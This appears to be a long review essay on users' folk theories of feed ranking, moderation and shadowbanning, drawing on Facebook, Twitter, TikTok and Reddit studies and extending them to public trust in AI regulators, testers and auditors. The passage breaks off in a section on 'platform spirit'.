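# Folk theories of algorithmic control and public trust in AI oversight

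## What folk theories are, and what it means to trust an overseer

Social media feeds, search engines and chatbots sort and filter what people see, and the companies that run them disclose little about how. Users notice the results, such as a post that nobody answers or a chatbot that refuses a request it accepted last week. They explain these results to themselves and one another, and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) call the explanations folk theories. A common one is the suppression belief, the idea that a company is deliberately hiding or restricting the user's posts, group or viewpoint.

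Such beliefs matter for AI oversight because AI companies make claims that almost no one can check for themselves, such as that a new model is too weak to help someone build a weapon. Regulators, government testers and independent researchers check some of these claims for the public. People who have believed for years that a platform was working against them may be just as suspicious of these checkers' findings. Most research on folk theories is about social media, however, so applying it to AI oversight is an extrapolation.

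### How a feed ranks and moderates posts

Ranking is the automated ordering of posts or results that decides what each user sees and how far a post travels. A typical feed begins by gathering candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble things the user has liked. A statistical model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each candidate, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the products:

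score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

In a made-up example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it appears higher up.

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's or AI company's rules by removing, labelling, restricting or refusing content. Removal takes a post down. Demotion leaves it up but shows it to fewer people, for example by multiplying its ranking score by a fraction. Halving a post's score from 0.45 to 0.225 could drop it below a competing post. The person who posted it can't see either score. She sees only that the post got few likes, which could also mean that readers found it dull. Scores differ for each reader, so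 asking a friend to look won't tell her whether the post was demoted.

Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, distinguish transparency about the process (publishing the rules under which moderators act) from transparency about the outcome (telling a user that moderators have acted against them). A platform can publish its rules and still shadowban a user, hiding their posts without telling them. Platforms have a reason to keep bans secret, because a spammer who learns of a ban will open a new account. But this means other users aren't told whether they have been banned either, including people against whom the platform has done nothing.

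### Folk theories and their neighbours

A folk theory is an informal explanation that users build from experience and hearsay to account for what a system does. Researchers haven't settled on one definition. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) identifies four, borrowed from anthropology and cognitive science or coined within the paper's own field. All four treat the knowledge as informal, but they differ on how intuitive or causal it must be. Researchers have also applied the term to a wide range of beliefs. Some users hold a rule of thumb (comments help a post reach more people), some sort people into "loud" and "quiet" posters, and some with little knowledge of the system think of the algorithm as a mysterious interloper.

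*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues) gives the most detailed account of how people arrive at these ideas. The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around one American university about the platform each posted to most. Participants combined what they saw on the platform with what they picked up elsewhere, without writing code or running tests, and most of their theories drew on several sources. Earlier work had found that people often become aware of an algorithm through a surprise, such as discovering that a close friend's post never appeared in their feed. The researchers also stress that people keep a folk theory because it is useful, and that a theory is good enough if it helps them reach the audience they want. Platforms keep changing, so a theory that worked last year may stop working. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path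 to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes users who have to keep re-evaluating their theories.

A folk theory can be true. A user who believes that comments spread a post further than likes do has a folk theory, and under the invented weights above she would be right. She differs from an expert in how she knows. An engineer inside the company can look up the weights, run a controlled test, and find out that a belief was wrong. The user has only her own posts and other people's stories to go on.

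A rumour is a claim that circulates, whereas a folk theory is an explanation that somebody uses. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumours as unverified statements that arise when people face ambiguity or threat and that help them make sense of it. "They're hiding posts about the strike" is a rumour when it passes from user to user, and it becomes material for a folk theory when a user explains her own empty comment section with it. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a rumour may be true or false, and that rumours can be especially valuable when official sources have an incentive to hide information.

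Conspiracy theories are harder to distinguish from folk theories. A conspiracy theory explains an important event by a secret plot among powerful people. Most folk theories of feeds involve no plot, but the suppression belief sometimes does, as when a user thinks that staff have agreed to bury one political party. It then belongs to both categories. Calling it a conspiracy theory doesn't refute it. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* sets out the philosophical view that some conspiracy theories are plausible and others are not. The usual reasons for doubting claims of secret action are also weaker on platforms, because secret demotion is an established moderation tool and doesn't require a plot.

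### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, lectures she gave for the BBC, that public debate about a "crisis of trust" had confused the two and had also measured trust badly. When pollsters ask people whether they trust doctors or journalists in general, people average over every doctor and journalist they can think of. Whatever they answer, they go on booking operations. O'Neill judges trust by what people do when they have a choice. For example, someone who really mistrusts the tap water boils it or buys bottled water. She concedes that when people have no choice, using a service shows neither trust nor mistrust.

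People can also place great trust in those who don't deserve it. In a 2009 talk, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gave the example of the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and contrasted them with parents who refused a safe measles vaccine. Finding out who deserves trust is much harder than polling people about whom they trust, because people who are untrustworthy have to hide it. Terminology adds to the confusion in AI research. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found researchers using "trustworthiness" both for a real property of a system and for people's impression of it. O'Neill's point depends on reserving the word for the real property, because a campaign that raises confidence in a careless company increases trust but leaves the public worse off.

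Legitimacy is the acceptance of a body's right to decide, even by people who dislike a particular decision. Most organisational research follows the sociologist Mark Suchman, who defined it as a general perception that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and beliefs. In *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), Suchman and his co-authors dropped "desirable", which invites confusion with reputation, and kept perceived appropriateness. They also distinguish organisations that people accept without thinking from those that somebody has examined and found proper. For example, consumers take an old food company for granted while the state inspects it periodically, and passing inspection gives the company less security than consumers' unquestioning acceptance does. New overseers of AI can't rely on such a habit of acceptance.

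The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that an institution can earn acceptance from people it rules against by using fair procedures. He breaks fair procedure down into voice (a chance to put one's case), neutrality, respectful treatment and a decision-maker whose motives seem sincere. His article in Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* describes a study of 1,656 people in Los Angeles and Oakland who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, 239 of them with a court. In a regression on willingness to accept a court's decision, the perceived fairness of the procedure had a standardised coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.20 for the fairness of the outcome and −0.11 for whether the outcome favoured the person. But people who have accepted a ruling may remember the procedure as fairer than they otherwise would. Tyler also cites experiments on trials, which had similar results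 and are less open to that objection.

In an interview published as the University of Virginia School of Law's *Tom Tyler Episode Transcript*, Tyler says that people comply while an officer stands in front of them, but that legitimacy keeps them following the rule after the officer leaves.

Suppose a translator is convinced that an AI company lies about what it does with her conversations. She complains to her country's data protection authority. An official takes her statement, obtains the company's records, and writes to explain that the company broke no law. She still thinks the company is dishonest and has stopped using its product, but she accepts that the authority had the right to decide and decided properly. Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity* (1994) gives some reason to expect cases like hers, since it reports research suggesting that procedure matters especially when people judge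 third-party authorities. That evidence comes from courts, police and managers, though *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, by Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, applies the approach to people who break a platform's rules. AI evaluators rarely deal with complainants, so it is an open question whether being heard and treated with respect can lead people to accept their decisions too.

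### Who oversees AI companies

An oversight institution is a body that checks AI or platform companies from outside. In 2026 these bodies differ most in what they can see and whether they can insist on seeing it.

| Kind of body | Examples | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The European Commission's AI Office; national data protection authorities | Documents that the law obliges a company to hand over. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself, including through access to source code |
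| Government testing institute | The UK AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The models themselves, sometimes before release, largely on terms agreed with the company |
| External auditor or evaluator | METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous behaviour; firms that audit large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act | For AI models, whatever the company agrees to open, often for a short time. Platform auditors in the EU have a legal right to the relevant data |
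| Independent research group | University laboratories; nonprofits that monitor platforms | What any user can see, plus data that a company shares or that EU law makes it share with approved researchers |

A company's own safety team doesn't belong on the list, however good its work, because it answers to the company. Its published results are self-audits, and they become safety claims when the company uses them to tell the public how dangerous or safe a system is.

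Ordinary people can't watch testing institutes or auditors at work, just as they can't watch a feed rank their posts. O'Neill asks who will guard the guardians and thinks the question has no complete answer, because every check on a trusted party depends on trusting someone else. A user who has explained one hidden process by bad intent can explain the next one the same way.

### From a hidden mechanism to distrust of the overseer

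The worry about AI oversight can be put as an argument in three steps:

1. Users who cannot see the mechanism infer that someone is controlling the outcome deliberately.
2. That inference lowers their trust in the company.
3. The distrust spreads to those who check the company, and to claims about other AI systems.

The claim that people infer deliberate control from unexplained losses of reach would gain support if users who lost reach without explanation blamed intent more often than comparable users who could see why. It would lose support if most of them blamed bad luck or a weak post, or if those who blamed the company had believed in suppression long before they lost reach. Reddit, a discussion site that does hide some users without telling them, provides partial evidence. One of its forums has a bot that tells anyone who posts there whether the site has hidden them. Suchow and colleagues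 counted 94,173 such enquiries in the forum's first decade, and in 96.6% of them the user had not been hidden. They then asked 500 suspicious users what had prompted their suspicion. The most common answer, from 16%, was less engagement than expected. Only 5.5% pointed to something controversial they had written, and some had mistaken technical glitches for a ban.

So people do sometimes read deliberate action into an ordinary dip. But the forum attracts only suspicious users, and nobody counted those who saw the same kind of dip and thought nothing of it. The study also separates the belief that Reddit secretly hides people, which is true, from a user's belief that Reddit is hiding them, which was false for nearly everyone who asked. Still, 3,247 of the enquiries came from people who were right, and they had detected something rather than merely inferred it.

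Suspecting a company of acting against them may lower people's trust in it, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already dislike a company may be quicker to blame it for a bad week. The best evidence that suspicion lowers trust would be an experiment that shows people the same removal with randomly assigned explanations and finds lower trust among those led to suspect intent. Evidence that trust was already low before the suspicion arose would weaken the claim, and so would evidence that believers kept relying on the company when they had an easy alternative. A folk theory can also leave trust unchanged. Someone who thinks she has worked out what the algorithm promotes may adjust her posts, get the audience she wanted, and feel no grievance.

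The worry about AI depends on distrust spreading to overseers, and this step has the most rival explanations. It would gain support if showing randomly chosen people news of one company's misconduct made them rate its auditor or an unrelated AI company less trustworthy. O'Neill describes how this might happen. She complains that commentators use a scandal such as the auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to suggest that the whole profession is rotten. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in AI systems. That fits with distrust spreading between institutions and AI systems, but it fits equally well with some people distrusting everything from the start.

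Distrust of a company could instead make people want a strong regulator and welcome its rulings, as the translator did. An overseer may also lose the public's trust through its own faults. O'Neill noticed that reported trust in Britain had fallen over the same decades in which audits and targets multiplied. She attributed this partly to the resulting evidence being unreadable to the people it was meant to reassure. If people disbelieve AI audits for that reason, correcting what users think about feeds will not make the audits more credible. The full argument also requires all three steps to hold for the same people, which separate studies of each step cannot establish.

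### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews are the best way to learn how somebody reasons, and they reveal theories that no survey designer would have thought to list. They don't show how common a theory is, and DeVito and colleagues, who interviewed 28 students and other young people from one university community, did not try to measure that. Interviews may also create the theories they record. Participants in that study arranged cards to show how the platform picks an audience, and someone who had never thought much about this may well produce a tidy model when handed the cards. Analysing public posts avoids the prompting but picks up only people who complain in public.

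Surveys can measure how common a belief is and which other attitudes go with it. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the AI studies they reviewed relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments and 8.4% used interviews. A survey taken at one time can't show whether suspicion caused distrust or followed from it. O'Neill's objection to polls is also hardest to address in research on oversight. People can leave a chatbot, so their conduct is some evidence of whether they trust it, but nobody chooses their regulator, which leaves researchers with little except what people say.

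An audit is a systematic check of a system or company against a stated question or standard, and an outside audit is the main way to find out whether a folk theory is correct. Researchers may set up matched test accounts and compare what each receives, or collect thousands of posts and measure how widely they spread. A difference between two groups shows that the system treats them differently, but not that anyone intended it, since readers' tastes or a clumsy spam filter could produce the same gap. Evidence of intent usually has to come from internal documents or staff. A finding of no difference applies only to the period and kind of post examined. Insiders can see far more, and DeVito and colleagues suspected that insiders and outside researchers might reach radically different views of how accurate users' theories are.

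Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence about causes, because chance alone decides who sees an explanation. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, such as two imaginary AI regulators, and the pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters. Most of these studies lack realism because they present an invented content removal or agency and measure reactions minutes later, among people who have lost nothing. Someone whose income depends on a feed has months to brood on a drop in views, and can usually discuss it with others who have the same complaint.

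## Facebook's News Feed: what users believed about ranking, and what changed when they saw it

An early study of Facebook used people's own accounts instead of inventing removals. Researchers at the University of Illinois and two other universities built FeedVis, a program that showed users which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out of their News Feed, the ranked stream of posts on the site's home page. They ran the study sessions between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space, a website about social research. At the time, many people didn't know that Facebook ranked or filtered anything.

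### Forty people and their missing posts

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 adults in and around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas that roughly matched the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and social class. Before showing them anything, the interviewers asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story to all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would. They believed the feed contained everything, and when they missed a friend's post they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or logging in too rarely.

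Most of the other 15 had worked out for themselves that a filter existed. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for one feed. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, because Facebook tells managers how many people each post reaches. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. The comparison is rough with so few people, but it suggests that people can use a filtered feed for years without discovering the filter. Those who discovered it were posting, changing their settings and checking what happened.

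FeedVis then showed participants two columns side by side, one with every post from their friends over the past week or less and the other with only the posts that had reached their feed. Fifteen of the people who hadn't known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the full column, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Nineteen of the 40, including some who had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry. Missing posts from close friends and family upset them most. Nine thought Facebook had no business choosing for them.

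Eleven people also found that they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted. A few thought that a friend had closed her account or chosen not to share posts with them. The participant whose words became the paper's title had never seen one friend's posts and concluded that they weren't close. So the hostile explanations that people brought to the session were mostly about other people. Users who don't know that a filter exists can explain missing posts only by their friends' motives or their own carelessness.

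The anger mostly faded before the end of the one-to-three-hour session. As participants scrolled through the hidden posts, many found likes, comments and birthday greetings exchanged between friends, and 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter. When the researchers let participants correct the filter, on average they moved 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", but they moved 43% of their friends to a different category of visibility.

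### Two to six months later

The researchers emailed all the participants two to six months afterwards, and 30 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Twenty-one had begun to steer the feed, for example by sorting posts by time, liking posts more selectively, or visiting the pages of friends they wanted to see more of. One reported feeling "less snubbed" when a post got little response, since many friends would never have seen it.

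The six who had become less satisfied worried about what they might be missing. The participant who had misjudged the friendship stopped using Facebook, explaining, "I felt like I was being lied to." After the session, this participant blamed the company instead of the friend.

Ten of the original 40 participants never replied. Even if all ten had become unhappy, 24 people would still have been at least as satisfied as before, so the missing replies can't overturn the main result. The lack of a comparison group matters more. Everyone who spent an afternoon discussing Facebook with a researcher also saw the hidden posts, so the conversation alone may have caused some of the changes. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of their behaviour.

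### What users thought the filter was doing

During the same sessions, participants speculated aloud about how the filter worked. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues sorted these speculations into ten folk theories in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016). Quartz listed the theories with quotations from users in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

| Theory | What the user believed |
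|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Text, photos and videos travel different distances; one user thought plain text went furthest |
| Narcissus | People see more from those who resemble them |
| Original content | A photo that a user uploads goes further than one she reshares |
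| Control panel | A user's settings, and the posts she hides, shape her feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | Frequent posters crowd out the others |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything, and nobody can know how it decides |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra exposure |
| Randomness | Facebook picks an arbitrary share of each friend's posts |

Several of these are reasonable guesses, and the first two resemble the scoring formula in the previous section. None involves Facebook working against a particular person or political side. The Eye of Providence comes closest, because one man inferred from the "very liberal posts" in his feed that Facebook had detected his politics. But he thought Facebook was catering to his views, and didn't accuse it of burying anyone else's.

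When asked how they would change what they saw, participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. Eight of the 40 could think of nothing to try. One woman, asked how she would get her cousin's story into her feed, answered, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

A wrong theory can still be useful. The researchers cited Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats, in which some householders treated the dial as a valve that releases more heat the further it turns. A thermostat actually switches the heating on and off around a set temperature, but Quartz notes that people with the valve theory sometimes used less energy.

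A wrong theory can also lead users to treat others unfairly. Eslami and colleagues cite research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures. In fact, the pictures filled feeds because other users liked them.

In a 2015 survey, Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked Facebook users directly whether their feeds showed them every post by their friends, and analysed the explanations they wrote. The users' beliefs varied widely. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) notes that some respondents named a mechanism, such as Facebook trying to supply relevant or popular posts. The survey question may suggest a filter to someone who has never thought of one, which the question about Sarah doesn't do, so the two methods may give different estimates of how many people know about the filtering.

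Rader and Gray also observed that users' behaviour both responds to the ranking and affects it. Suppose a woman stops seeing her cousin's posts and decides that he has lost interest in her, so she stops visiting his page and liking his posts. The ranking system then predicts that she is less likely to engage with his posts and shows her even fewer. Her explanation seems better supported each week, although her cousin has done nothing to justify it.

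### How a theory forms and changes

In the 28 interviews introduced in the previous section, DeVito and colleagues traced how users develop a theory. The process begins with a goal. Twelve participants wanted their posts to show them as they really were, nine wanted a polished image, five wanted to avoid quarrels, and two named no goal. Next, the user looks for clues. Twenty-five participants drew on the platform itself, for instance by noticing whose posts kept appearing, and half of all participants combined such clues with advice from friends or articles. Everyone who relied on the platform alone had above-average internet skills, and everyone who relied only on outside advice had below-average skills.

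One participant, a student who had recently arrived from India, posted photos to show friends at home what life in America was like, but they got little attention. While searching Instagram for news of a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and began adding them to posts. More people responded, including the friends the photos were meant for. The student now believes that posts spread on Instagram mainly through hashtags. Nobody tested whether the hashtags caused the improvement, and the student had no reason to, since the friends were now responding.

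Other participants checked a hunch against a second source before acting on it. One noticed in high school that strangers' posts appeared in the feed when friends commented on them. This participant then experimented with likes, talked to friends and felt sure after a boyfriend confirmed the idea, which he had got from a Reddit post. Several confirmations may therefore provide less independent evidence than the user thinks.

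Some people also tried to explain why the company built the system that way. A participant who saw celebrities at the top of Instagram reasoned that the company earned money from them. This is plausible, but the participant was relying on a general idea of how companies behave. Creators who conclude that a platform is suppressing them make a similar inference, but attribute a more hostile motive to the company.

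The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories to be malleable and eight to be rigid, and could not classify three. They based this on how confidently participants spoke, how consistently they behaved, and how they responded when the interviewer handed them extra cards naming factors they hadn't mentioned. Some participants may have accepted a new card out of politeness, so the results probably overstate how easily people change their minds outside a laboratory. The eight with rigid theories relied mostly on their own observations and had taken little from other people. An official explanation may have the least effect on users like them.

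DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks, with regular prompts and follow-up interviews, to learn how people revise their theories when a platform changes. The participants weren't professional creators, but many LGBTQ+ users have strong reasons to care who sees a post, for example because they are out to friends but not to family. Revision starts when a user notices a change, which is hard because changes are often small and unexpected. DeVito counts as a change any difference that a user perceives and thinks relevant to their goals, so users can revise a theory even when the platform hasn't altered anything.

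How users revised their theories depended on how complex their theorising already was and on their relationship with the platform. The role of that relationship fits the possibility, raised in the previous section, that distrust comes before suspicion.

### #RIPTwitter

In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by predicted relevance instead of by time. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days of the protest, excluding retweets. They classified 10,050 by hand and used these to train software that classified the rest. In the hand-classified set, 68% of the tweets were negative and only 77 tweets were positive.

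Only 23% of those tweets expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of these theories were vague predictions that an algorithm would spoil the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. About three in ten named a criterion, such as popularity or the user's supposed interests. In 266 tweets, about 12% of the theories and under 3% of the tweets the researchers read, users predicted that Twitter would show people whatever served Twitter. One wrote, "You'll see only what Twitter says you'll see." Some users suspected deliberate control, but anger at losing a familiar service was much more common.

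People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. Those who used Twitter to follow sports or breaking news objected that ranking would bury live updates, and those who thought the change was about money tended to predict a feed run in the company's interest. Their theories may have shaped their complaints, but the researchers point out that people attached to live updates could also have formed a theory afterward to explain the threat to them. People also chose to join the protest, so the tweets can't show what ordinary Twitter users believed.

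Twitter ended up adding only some small features to promote relevant tweets. The protesters were reacting to a rumour, and a tool like FeedVis could not have helped them because there was no ranked timeline to inspect. But Twitter, since renamed X, later adopted a ranked feed, so the protesters were wrong mainly about the timing. Protest can also change a product, as it did in 2006, when a backlash against Facebook's new News Feed led the company to apologise and re-engineer it.

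### Larger samples, other platforms and other countries

The Facebook studies were small and most of their participants lived near one American university, but some evidence suggests that the results apply more widely. A Pew Research Center survey, quoted in beSpacific's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, found that notable shares of adult US users lacked a clear understanding of the feed and felt that ordinary users had little control over it. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors describing the Facebook News Feed and Twitter. They grouped the metaphors into broader theories with a second sample of 1,547 people and repeated the grouping with a third of 1,597. Their method can show which attitudes go together across many people, but it reveals less than an interview about how any one person reached a belief.

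For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica, held four focus groups with 22 users and had people draw how they thought the music service chose songs. One of the two main theories they found was that Spotify is a social being that can recommend music because it keeps its users under surveillance. This resembles the Eye of Providence theory, but concerns songs rather than friends' posts.

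Recent research now covers feeds that draw heavily on strangers' posts, where users often wonder why something keeps appearing. In interviews, 14 current and former TikTok users described their theories about unwanted videos they couldn't get rid of, and their tactics for removing them. Among 20 Instagram users of various nationalities, some thought they could manage their recommendations and some saw the feed as a signal of their own interests. Young adults in another project often found themselves engaging with low-quality posts they didn't endorse. All of these people assumed an algorithm shaped their feeds, unlike most of the 40 participants in Illinois. Interviewers no longer have to reveal that a filter exists, so they are less likely to see the shock that FeedVis caused, or the relief that followed it.

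### Whether the lesson holds when people suspect a motive

FeedVis corrected some wrong and hurtful beliefs, and most participants ended up no less satisfied with Facebook. But the conditions were favourable. A researcher sat with each participant for hours, the hidden posts were mostly trivial, and participants had little at stake beyond some missed news from friends. Someone who already believes that Facebook is burying her party's posts would search the same two columns for evidence of that, and would probably find some among the hidden posts.

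FeedVis showed people which posts Facebook had hidden, but not the weights or predictions behind each choice. They came up with the harmless explanation themselves after reading the posts. Being able to judge each case may have calmed them more than learning that an algorithm existed. Eslami's doctoral dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (2019, under her full surname, Eslamimehdiabadi), reports that explaining how an algorithm filtered reviews helped people understand its decisions but did not change whether they agreed with them. Randomised experiments test the effects of explanations more directly.

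None of these researchers asked about AI companies or the bodies that check them. The closest equivalent to FeedVis would be a chatbot that showed users which rule had led it to refuse a request, so that they could judge the refusal themselves. Safety testing is harder to open to the public in this way. A government tester who finds that a model is too weak to help someone build a weapon can publish that conclusion, but publishing every question and answer behind it might help the people the test was meant to stop.

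## Shadowbanning: how creators conclude that they are being suppressed

The participants in the Facebook studies had mostly missed some news from friends. Creators post to build an audience, and they can lose income, customers or a political following when a feed stops showing their work. They have no tool like FeedVis. When today's video gets 4,000 views and last week's got 10,000, they have to work out why, and many conclude that the platform has shadowbanned them.

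### From chat rooms to ranked feeds

Moderators were shadowbanning users before the practice had a name. Duane Roelands helped run Quartz BBS, a collection of chat rooms on a Rutgers University server in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He told Rekdal, in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, that he and his fellow moderators made abusive users invisible to everyone else. Troublemakers who seemed to be ignored might lose interest and leave. Roelands later had doubts, because hidden users never learned what they had done wrong, and regulars who noticed that someone had vanished tried to humiliate the hidden user in public. The word "shadowban" seems to date from 2001, when moderators of the website Something Awful began limiting the reach of people who joined its forums to harass others, according to *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

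A user can detect that sort of shadowban by logging out and looking for the post. Demotion in a ranked feed is harder to spot because the post is still there. In 2017, more than a dozen Instagram users told the reporter Taylor Lorenz that their posts no longer appeared in hashtag searches or on the page where people browse strangers' posts. A year later, Facebook and Instagram became the first major platforms to admit that they reduced the spread of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking their rules. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* lists YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok among the platforms that later announced similar policies.

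In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) is reluctant to adopt the companies' word "borderline" and finds the critics' words, "shadowbanning" and "suppression", more compelling. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen defines shadow bans as moderation sanctions that the people affected can't detect. By that definition, even a mild demotion is a shadow ban if the platform keeps it secret. Users often apply the word more broadly, to any unexplained loss of reach.

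A company can truthfully deny shadowbanning, in the sense of hiding someone's posts from everybody, while it secretly demotes thousands of posts. A creator who hears the denial cannot tell which practice the company means.

### How many people believe it has happened to them

The best-known survey comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit that works on privacy and civil rights online. Gabriel Nicholas, then a researcher there, published the results in 2022. Among respondents, who were under 70 and used social media at least a few times a week, 9.2% believed that a platform had shadowbanned them during the past year. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* lists the figures by platform: 8.1% of Facebook users, 4.1% of Twitter users, 3.8% of Instagram users and 3.2% of TikTok users.

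The Conversation reports that the 9.2% figure comes from 1,006 people. Rekdal gives a total of 1,205 respondents, 274 of whom believed they had been shadowbanned, which would be 23%. The larger share doesn't describe the public, because the Center for Democracy & Technology set a quota of 300 recent believers so that it could ask them detailed questions, according to its questionnaire, *CDT Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022).

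The 9.2% includes both people who had "known" that a platform was blocking their profile or posts while everything looked normal to them and people who merely had a feeling that it was. But the word "blocked" in the questionnaire may have put off people who thought that a platform was showing their posts less often, so a looser wording might have found more believers.

The centre asked believers what had first made them suspect a shadowban, allowing up to two answers. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, report that 44% chose a drop in engagement and 42% chose looking for their own content from a second account. A drop in engagement was the most common clue and also the most ambiguous. The Reddit users whom Suchow and colleagues surveyed also cited low engagement, but some suspected a shadowban because of visible moderation, with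 10.6% citing a removed post and 6.2% a removed comment.

Among respondents who told the CDT they believed they had been shadowbanned, 39% thought the platform had targeted them for their political views and 29% for their position on social issues. Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that these respondents were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. But believing in suppression doesn't always mean blaming an employee with a grudge. When the CDT asked who had flagged the content, the possible answers included an algorithm, a group's moderator and another user.

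Nicholas also interviewed about two dozen people who thought they had been shadowbanned or who worked with such people. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (Nicholas, 2022), an essay for The Atlantic, reports that they felt a mysterious cabal had singled them out for breaking a rule they had never heard of. Yet 81% of the social media users in the survey thought shadowbanning was justified in some cases. Many people apparently accept its use against others, such as spammers or harassers, but object when they think a platform has used it on people like them.

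### How the suspicion grows

For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West surveyed users who had experienced moderation around the time of the 2016 American election. She told Rekdal that she had thought of moderation as a platform deleting a post or suspending an account, but some respondents also counted an unexplained loss of followers, or far fewer likes than usual on a post about a sensitive topic. Some believed that the company was deliberately suppressing their point of view. Others blamed hostile users who had coordinated to report their posts, and some had no theory and only wanted to know what to do differently.

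Creators often infer that they are being suppressed from the timing of a drop in views. After one TikTok user posted videos from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and returned to her usual material, her views fell from thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to barely 1,000. She told Time that it was hard to see this as anything but shadowbanning. The protests were major national news, so her videos about them may have drawn an audience with no interest in her other posts. But suppression could also explain the drop, because activists' videos did appear less often on TikTok's main feed that summer. The company blamed a technical glitch.

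Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*. The participants believed that the algorithm held back content linked to race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity or activism. The researchers named this the identity strainer theory, in which the feed works like a kitchen strainer that lets some kinds of people through and catches others. Someone who holds this theory can feel suppressed after noticing whose faces do and don't appear in her feed, even if her own views haven't fallen.

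Creators rarely reach these conclusions alone. In *The Shadow Banning Controversy* (2022), Laura Savolainen analysed what users wrote to one another about shadowbanning and called their stories "algorithmic folklore", beliefs that pass informally between people and can conflict with the official account. Her material shows how the idea spreads, though people who join discussions of shadowbanning are more likely than most to believe in it. Creators who have read many such stories already have an explanation when their own view counts fall.

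Some users also investigate suspected shadowbans together. *What are you doing, TikTok?* (Delmonaco, Mayworm and colleagues, 2024) draws on qualitative surveys and interviews with marginalised users. The University of Michigan, where several of the researchers worked, says they use the term "collaborative algorithm investigation" for users testing one another's suspicions and reporting back. Participants described frustration and lost engagement, and some changed what they posted to avoid another shadowban. Some attributed their shadowbans to a deliberate policy against people like them.

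### Judging a platform's character

Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, in *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, studied how users form a view of a whole company from a single moderation decision. "Platform spirit" is a user's idea of what a platform is for and what it values, based on the company's public statements, features and actions. The researchers interviewed 24 adults from racial, gender or sexual minorities, for 52 minutes on average. All of them had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

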